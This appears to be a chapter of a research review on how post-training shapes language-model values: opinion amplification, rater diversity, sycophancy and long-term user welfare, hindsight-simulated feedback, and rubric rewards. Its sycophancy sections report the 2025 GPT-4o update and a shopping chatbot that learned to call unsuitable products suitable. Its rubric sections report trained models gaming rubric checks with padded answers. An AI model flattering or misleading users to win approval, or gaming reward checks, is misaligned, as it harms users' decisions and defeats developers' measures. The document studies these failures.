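*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) measured how training responds to different mixtures of opinion. Liu, Xu and colleagues chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They created eleven sets of training examples, in which the share reflecting the first group's answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. No raters took part, so inconsistent judgment can't explain the results.

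They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. All five began with imitation of example answers. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. (GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favors those that score above the average.)

The researchers then counted how often each model's answers matched each group. If 70% of the examples favored one group and 85% of the matching answers favored it, the amplification was 15 percentage points. The table gives the averages over all five paths and all unequal mixtures that included both groups. Covered questions are those paraphrased in the training data.

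| Groups compared by | Covered questions, range across models | Other questions, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Political party | +11.5 to +12.1 points | −5.4 to +0.8 points |
| Education | +5.5 to +14.2 points | −17.7 to −11.9 points |
| Religion | +11.6 to +14.1 points | −4.8 to −4.2 points |

On covered questions, the average can be at most 25 points, which a model would reach by always giving the larger group's answer. Most averages are about half that. On other questions, the models still leaned toward the larger group, but usually less than the training data did.

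Liu and colleagues still found amplification on covered questions when they compared full answer probabilities instead of only the most likely answers. It was strongest after imitation alone and after training that ended with DPO, and weakest after training that ended with GRPO. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers followed the mixture much more closely. They still favored the larger group, but exaggerated its lead only slightly.

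Learned preferences were sometimes hard to remove. The researchers took eleven versions of Llama with different political leanings and trained them further on new mixtures. A second round of imitation restored balance in every version when the new mixture was roughly even. DPO on an even mixture left the versions close to where they had started, and those with extreme leanings needed a clear majority of opposing examples to regain balance. The formula for the best policy predicts this, because evenly split data give both answers the same score and the policy keeps its starting odds. When the training sequence included GRPO, some versions did not regain balance with any mixture.

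The preferences could also spread through data with no opinions in it. Smaller models trained on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks, including mathematics problems, picked up some of its preference for one group.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. But amplification also occurred when the training mix included general data or when training started from models that already followed instructions.

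### Remedies and their evidence

Matched prompts that differ only in group are the most direct test for unequal treatment, and the salary and dialect experiments are good evidence that they reveal gaps you can't see in a single answer. Everything else in the prompts has to stay the same, because other details can change the answer too. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) found that GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 depending on whether the employee or the employer asked, which is more than any gender gap that Born and colleagues found.

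A matched test can reveal differences, but people still have to judge which ones are unfair. Good medical advice may differ between men and women, for example. The test also covers only the groups and tasks that a developer thinks to include, and the developer still has to fix any gap it reveals.

To train against a gap, a developer could score answers in sets. In the salary example, the score for a pair of answers could be

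score for the man's answer + score for the woman's answer − c × (gap between the two salaries)

where c sets the price of unequal advice. The two ordinary scores have to stay in the formula, because a chatbot could eliminate the gap by telling both applicants to ask for $60,000.

There is little evidence that this kind of training works. In the closest test, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets alone, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which traits improved. In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied from run to run.

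Unequal influence among raters needs other remedies. Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve legitimate disagreement, and recommend publishing each rater's judgments instead of a single combined label. If the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries had supplied training data, averaging their scores could have set a standard that none of them held. With individual labels, a developer can see such a split and train a reward model to predict the range of opinions instead of one score.

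The case for this rests mostly on argument, because Xu and colleagues ran no new experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models still score one response clearly above the other in disputed pairs, even when trained on every individual judgment, which suggests that keeping the labels is not enough. The opinion-mixture experiments give some indirect support. A second round of imitation on an even mixture restored balance, and a developer must know which group each judgment came from to build such a mixture. Filtering by agreement makes this harder, because it discards some of the minority's judgments before training starts.

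Xu and colleagues also suggest recruiting raters the way a good survey recruits respondents. A developer would define the population the model should serve, set quotas for different groups, and give more weight to groups with too few raters. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies do this, because major developers almost stopped describing their raters after 2022.

Recruiting a wider range of raters may not be enough for a reward model to learn what a new group prefers. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model on 25 different subsets of the Community Alignment dataset and compared its predictions for pairs it had and had not seen in training. It did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with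 less education.

The reward model had apparently memorized many of their choices without learning a pattern that applied to other people in the group. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or the topics discussed that would explain this. The cause could be education or something about the second round, such as how the organizers found people. A developer who recruits a new group should therefore test the reward model on members whose judgments weren't used to train it. Even a perfectly representative group of raters would not close the salary gap if each saw only one applicant at a time.

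## Long-term welfare and relationships with users

A rater could notice unequal treatment by reading enough answers to different people, but reading more answers would not show whether a piece of advice served its user well a year later. The rater can only predict that outcome, and the answer itself can influence the prediction.

### Rating advice before the outcome

Suppose the brother in the savings question has a 60% chance of repaying the loan. Lending is worth 1 to the user if he repays and −2 if he doesn't, so on average it is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2. Keeping the money is worth 0, which is better.

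Answer A's firm recommendation convinces the user that repayment is 90% likely, while Answer B leaves them with an accurate estimate. If the user rates each answer by how well they expect things to turn out, A wins easily:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repayment, as the user sees it | 90% | 60% |
| Decision | Lend | Keep the money |
| Value the user expects | +0.7 | 0 |
| True average value | −0.2 | 0 |

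The user wants the right thing and reasons correctly, but from a false belief that came from Answer A. Most readers would share the error, so more ratings wouldn't correct it, and training can raise ratings without improving the advice. An answer that convinced the user that repayment was 99% likely would raise the expected value from 0.7 to 0.97, but the loan would be just as risky.

The problem disappears if the user already knows how reliable the brother is, because neither answer then changes the estimate. It also does no harm if users ignore the advice, but many follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. In another experiment the paper cites, however, people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

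### What Claude's users approved of

Companies rarely learn what users do after a conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, looked for clues in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. They distinguished three kinds of potential:

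- Reality distortion means that the chatbot could give the user false beliefs. A mild case is failing to correct a mistaken statistic, and a severe one is confirming a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion means that the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion means that the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the chatbot. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe.

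To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic published these approximate frequencies:

| Potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
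| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who ask for personal advice.

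These rates are rough. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test, because a program that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level in all but the severe cases. The screening step also wrongly excluded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion and across topics. When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, approval was well below average for distorted actions and value judgments. For example, some users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me." But approval stayed above average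 when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it, much like someone who rates Answer A before the loan is due.

The study compared different conversations and did not follow users over time, so its results do not establish that users changed their minds. Only some users give ratings, and they tend to react to conversations that stand out. The study could detect harm only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, so it would have missed a user who regretted a message and never came back. The way harm was identified also partly explains the low ratings after it, because a remark such as "you made me do stupid things" is both the sign of harm and a complaint about the chatbot.

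Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favors disempowering answers. They chose 360 artificial prompts that tended to produce such answers, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best from samples of increasing size, and the share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed. This reward model therefore did not show the users' bias toward such answers, which counts against the simplest version of the easy-to-judge account. But it did not protect users either, since a reward model that valued their independence would have lowered the share. The AI model that classified the answers was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

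### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' immediate approval had a more visible effect at OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

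OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

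A modest shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 2 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

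OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it missed much the same problems as the new reward signal. Some expert testers did say that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they couldn't measure what they had noticed. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results it could measure and released the model anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

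OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems with honesty or personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say how it would measure that.

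This case is good evidence that users' approval can make a widely used model behave worse. It is weaker evidence about how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that separates them. The case also shows that the outcome depends on the whole mix of signals, since the earlier mix had kept flattery under control.

### Effects over several weeks

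Several randomized trials have measured how chatbots affect people over longer periods. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one of which recruited 1,364 people in the United States. Most of them discussed personal problems with a version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks, while a control group used no chatbot. Some got a sycophantic version that supported their views, others a neutral version, and others a version that challenged them. The researchers chose situations in which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

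People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it and found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral version. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as willing to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, become less humble about their opinions or feel less understood by others, and their overall mood was no worse. The harm was small and limited to certain outcomes, at least after three weeks.

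A single conversation with a chatbot may affect how people handle conflicts. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real dispute with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The sycophantic version had instructions to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. According to a summary by Sharma and colleagues, participants who used it were less willing to repair the relationship. In a related test with 1,099 people, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

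Friendliness can also lose its appeal with time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made some versions seek a personal relationship with the user and others avoid one. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, and never found them more helpful. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would have been right that these versions were more engaging, but would have overestimated their lead almost threefold.

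Users of the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this difference grew over the month. In 23% of all participants, sadness at parting increased while liking for the chatbot fell, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of dependence. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. However, they were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than harmed them.

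The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, they became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could explain both changes. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk longer.

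Two other trials had better comparisons. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 new university students. After two weeks of daily contact, those who texted another student were less lonely, while a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students given Flourish, an app meant to improve well-being, did slightly better on loneliness and sense of belonging. A chatbot's purpose may therefore matter as much as its warmth.

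None of these trials lasted long enough to show effects over a year, and they measured people's feelings and relationships more than whether particular advice worked. On average, the harms and benefits over a few weeks seem small. The trials support the narrower point that first impressions of a chatbot poorly predict how people will feel about it later.

### Judging after the outcome

If raters judge too early, developers could let them see what happens first. Waiting a year for each rating would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who had to choose among three products. The chatbot could see every feature, but the shoppers had to ask. Training took four steps:

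1. A language model playing the shopper talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulated the outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution that the shopper needed.
3. An AI judge saw the outcome and chose the better of two such interactions.
4. The chatbot learned from these choices in the usual way.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on judgments made before the outcome was known. They also scored how well each purchase served the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

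A small Llama 2 model trained on immediate judgments reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' purchases averaged −0.71. It had learned to describe unsuitable products as suitable. When the model was trained on judgments made in hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the purchases averaged +0.18.

The researchers then tested two versions of a Llama 3 model on 200 people. These participants rated the chatbot after making their decision and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

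| Outcome for human shoppers | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The problem is unusually severe in the shopping task because shoppers could not check anything the chatbot said. A user who can look up a product's features would catch some of the false claims at once.

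The method depends on the simulation, but the simulation need not be perfect. When the small Llama 2 model simulated the outcomes itself, in place of a much larger model, its shoppers' purchases still averaged +0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the user's hopes.

This removes the incentive to mislead, but a consistent error in the simulation can still train the model to give bad advice. If simulated brothers repaid 90% of loans when real ones repaid 60%, judges would see mostly good outcomes and reward advice to lend. Such errors are harder to avoid for family loans than for a television's features, which are on record, because nobody has a reliable model of how a loan affects a family.

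The simulation also has to run for long enough. If each month counts for γ times as much as the month before, then after n months the share of the possible difference between two answers that remains unseen is at most

γⁿ

With γ at 0.9, simulating one year of outcomes could miss 28% of the difference, while simulating three years would miss at most 2%. But a simulation of a family's next three years is presumably less accurate than one of its next year, so a longer simulation doesn't necessarily give a better judgment.

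Developers could also ask real users to rate an answer again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot's answers on topics such as travel, shopping or homework. If an email on the same subject arrives later, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows them the conversation and asks for a second rating. Users decide each time whether to share their browsing history from between the two ratings.

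Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 of the conversations, lowering it for 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that their employer had repealed it.

The result is only suggestive. Of the five qualities, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and that change would not have been significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on a similar subject does not prove that the user acted on the advice. Two days is also too short to learn whether a brother will repay a loan. Still, the trial shows that developers can collect later judgments during ordinary use.

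### Is it paternalistic to doubt users' approval?

All of these remedies assume that a user's first reaction may be wrong. Users could reasonably reply that they know what they want and that an AI company should not decide otherwise. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day, for example, is not making a mistake. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people briefly tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

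Sharma and colleagues suggest that high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, which is not always harmful, as when patients rely on a doctor. They also warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own may disempower that user, even with good intentions. Their own test has some of this problem. If a user asked for a moral opinion, a direct answer could count as disempowering, while a refusal or a question about the user's own values would not. Many adults would find the refusal or the question more patronizing than the direct answer.

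Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes "technocratic and paternalistic traps" in any attempt to optimize people's well-being. Its example is Facebook, which began promoting "meaningful" interactions in its news feed in 2018. Facebook surveyed users about what they found meaningful, but not about whether this was the right goal. A related change to videos cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, but the company never published evidence that anyone was better off. The essay argues that the people affected should help choose the goal, but says nobody knows how to ask a billion of them.

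It also points out that companies already optimize these systems for something, so doing nothing is a choice too. This is a strong reply to the charge of paternalism. A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs ratings has chosen to count users' first reactions and ignore their later ones, and users never agreed to that either.

A second reply is that hindsight relies on the user's own judgment. In the shopping experiment, 64% of the people advised by the conventionally trained chatbot regretted their decisions by their own standards. But a later judgment is not always better. If the brother had a 90% chance of repaying, lending would be a good decision, yet one user in ten would lose the money and might blame the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues avoid this question by recording both ratings without declaring either correct.

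How the chatbot handles a concern also matters. In Answer B, it states a risk and asks a question, but it doesn't refuse to help with the loan or tell the user what to value. The user can still lend the money. Giving people accurate information they may not like is much easier to defend than withholding help they have asked for.

Companies can also let users choose from several personalities, as OpenAI promised to do. But the 500 people who compared chatbots chose after three short exchanges with each, without knowing about the later effects on satisfaction with friends and family. Their choice therefore has the same weakness as an early rating. Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing whether a warning about those effects would change people's preferences. If most people still chose the agreeable chatbot after the warning, overriding their choice would be much harder to justify.

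## Training values that raters cannot score reliably

A developer who can't get reliable ratings for a value can break it into smaller questions that people or AI judges can answer consistently. The developer can also teach the value through written principles and example answers, without rating every answer for it. If either approach works, it matters much less that the value is hard to judge.

### From a value to a checklist

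Nobody can directly score whether an answer to the savings question serves the user's long-term welfare. A developer could write a rubric instead:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that the brother may never repay | 3 |
| States the tax rules correctly | 3 |
| Asks how the user would cope without the money | 2 |
| Recommends a written agreement | 1 |
| Mentions the effect on the family | 1 |

An AI judge marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is usually

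reward = points for the items met / total points

Answer A recommends a signed agreement but meets no other rubric item, so it scores 0.1. Answer B scores 0.8, although a hurried rater might reject it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the right-or-wrong mark used in mathematics as a rubric with one item.

Breaking a value into parts can make people agree about it much more often. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied goal displacement, in which a chatbot offers reassurance in place of the help a user asked for. In one example, a frightened user who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. An answer that displaces the goal tells them to take time to process the news and reach out to friends.

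Raters score each answer from 0 to 3 on whether it advances the user's stated goal, whether it deals with any fact that makes the goal unrealistic, and how far reassurance has replaced substance. For the last score, raters ignore every purely supportive sentence. They give a 0 or 1 if a complete answer remains and a 3 if almost nothing remains.

Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 answers from 18 models themselves, after calibrating on ten shared examples. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.756 for displacement to 0.909 for unrealistic goals. High agreement was likely because they had developed the scales together. Agreement between two people recruited online is a better test, and their kappas ranged from 0.786 to 0.891 on 191 of the answers.

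However, the raters didn't have to work out what each user needed, because a description of each scenario listed the user's goal and the facts that made it hard to achieve. The instructions also prohibited raters from adding facts of their own. Ariel and Laban had already made the hardest judgments when they wrote the scenarios. The result shows that other people can apply those judgments consistently, but not that they would have made the same judgments themselves.

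Each scale also covers only part of what makes advice good. In another example, a user with $12,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. A sample answer names several coins and says that a small investment isn't unreasonable. It scores 1 for displacement because most of it is substantive, and a 1 doesn't count as displaced. The problem does show up on the scale for unrealistic goals. Answer A would also pass the deletion test, even with its false tax claim. Ariel and Laban say that a low displacement score doesn't show that advice is correct or safe.

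Detailed criteria did not produce the same agreement in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that talk with adolescents about mental health. Clinicians helped develop its 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review. Ten clinicians then scored 30 simulated conversations, with three scoring each one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.55, below the recommended minimum of 0.67. Mock and colleagues attribute this to real differences in clinical judgment. For example, the clinicians could not agree on how actively a chatbot should ask about risks when the questions might introduce new worries.

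The researchers also tried four ways of asking AI judges to apply the criteria. Scoring one criterion at a time produced more ratings with a clear majority and made it easier to compare the ratings with the clinicians' comments. They used only eight conversations in this test and did not examine whether the method would help clinicians agree.

### What models learn from a checklist

A model can score well on a rubric without serving the value the rubric is meant to measure. A third answer to the savings question could tell the user to lend the money, then add a sentence for each rubric item. It would warn that the brother may not repay, state the tax rules, ask whether the user could cope without the money, suggest signing an agreement, and tell the user to think of the family. This answer would score 1.0 even if the user plainly couldn't afford the loan.

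In experiments, models have learned to write answers much like this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Three leading AI models then compared its medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

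The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable. A developer can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. A rubric can therefore still favor easily judged qualities through its choice of items. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

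Adding the missing qualities to the rubric may not be enough. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), the rubrics for ordinary chat included items about conciseness, but the reward for those items fell steadily during training while the total reward rose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on adding up the points. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics. They then tested it on criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. An AI judge scored both sets of criteria:

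| How training used the rubric | Rubric score | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, in groups that must be met together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever," the model trained on added points gave a reply of about 10,900 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the referral in a long text.

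Before any training, the researchers found the incentive by editing the model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Grouping items changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose a model tells parents when to seek emergency care in 20% of answers, mentions fluids in 90% and mentions taking the temperature in 90%. If these three items form a group and are independent, the model meets all three in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16.2%, of answers. Including the emergency advice in 30% of answers raises this to 24.3%, a gain of 8.1 points. Mentioning fluids in every answer raises it from 16.2% to only 18%, a gain of 1.8 points. If the items' points were added up with equal weights, both improvements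 would earn the same.

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, and a single overall score recovered slightly more. Scoring criteria separately may therefore be useful for measuring a model's behavior but harmful if the developer trains on the sum of the scores. None of these methods brought the model back to its starting level. Part of the remaining gap exists because the untrained model's cautious answers scored well with the physicians but left out most of what the rubrics required.

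A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model also restored the physicians' scores, but it weakened the incentive on measured tasks so much that the model almost stopped learning.

The damage also depends on the subject. On a comparable measure for each subject, training on added points lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved, though the models trained on writing may have learned to integrate new material instead of tacking it on. Rubrics may also work better alongside other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of rubrics and checkable answers outperformed either alone.

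### AI judges in place of raters

The medical training used 300 steps, each with 64 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, or 153,600 answers in total. At five minutes each, people would need 12,800 hours to score them. An AI judge makes such training practical and can apply the same instructions to every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a cheap judge with one that was more accurate but much more expensive to run, and they say price is partly why developers still often use weak judges.

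How well AI judges match people depends on the criterion. Ariel and Laban had two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, score the same answers as their human raters. The table shows weighted kappas:

| Scale | Two outside raters | Two AI judges | AI judges' average against outside raters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances the user's goal | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Deals with unrealistic goals | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
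| Displacement | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with the outside raters on every scale. A shared bias would produce this pattern, although the judges' agreement with each other was measured on all 4,134 answers and the other comparisons used only 191. The judges agreed least with people on displacement, the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Ariel and Laban therefore recommend AI judges only for screening and keep human scores for comparing models.

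In the adolescent-safety study, the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 pairs of a conversation and a criterion, but in most of these pairs the criterion didn't apply to the conversation. Both the judge and the majority rated the chatbot's response in only 58 cases, and their agreement on those, measured by alpha, was 0.66. That is higher than the clinicians' 0.55 among themselves, but the comparison favors the judge because it leaves out the cases in which the clinicians had no majority, which were presumably the hardest.

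Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges of very different quality made similar kinds of mistakes. Both of their training judges gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, implied a required point without stating it, or mentioned a related topic. The weak judge made these mistakes about seven times as often, but in nearly the same proportions. A second judge may therefore miss what the first one missed, as the correlated judges did in earlier experiments.

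Training also changes how much a judge's mistakes matter, because the policy learns which mistakes earn reward. At regular points in training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited items that all three of their reference judges rejected. When the model was trained with a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement after its peak, while the other kept improving. Each result comes from a single training run, but better judges seem to help a great deal. Developers should therefore retest a judge on the answers that the policy writes after training.

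Someone still has to judge whether the final model is better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger AI judge and looks for cases where that judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. It correctly argues that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, but a changing bias could. For example, a judge that penalizes long answers will score a policy more harshly as its answers get longer.

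Two judges can also give opposite verdicts. In the science experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where neither judge had a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in about 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in about 90%. A developer using only one of these judges could have concluded that the training succeeded or that it failed, depending on the judge. When judges disagree this much, people with the relevant expertise have to read the answers.

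### Written principles and examples

A rubric usually applies to one question, while a written principle is meant to apply to all of them. Anthropic introduced training with written principles in 2022 as Constitutional AI. A model answered harmful requests, used the principles to criticize its answers, and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a language model used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human judgments of harmlessness, though people still judged helpfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric-based training to this method.

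Anthropic has since moved from short principles toward explanation. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 mostly gives reasons instead of rules, and says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its public Model Spec around five values. Faithfulness to what people intend is the foundation, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that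 supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on.

These are close to the values that raters find hardest to see in a single answer. Naming them gives a developer something to train toward, but it does not show that the training works. OpenAI said that its current models don't fully reflect the new document and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

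Critics doubt that such documents settle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the answer, so the examples teach little about what to do when values conflict. Spizzirri (2026) makes a philosophical version of this objection in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that the principle "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict between two values without specifying which should take priority. Some values may have no common measure, in which case no set of weights would be correct.

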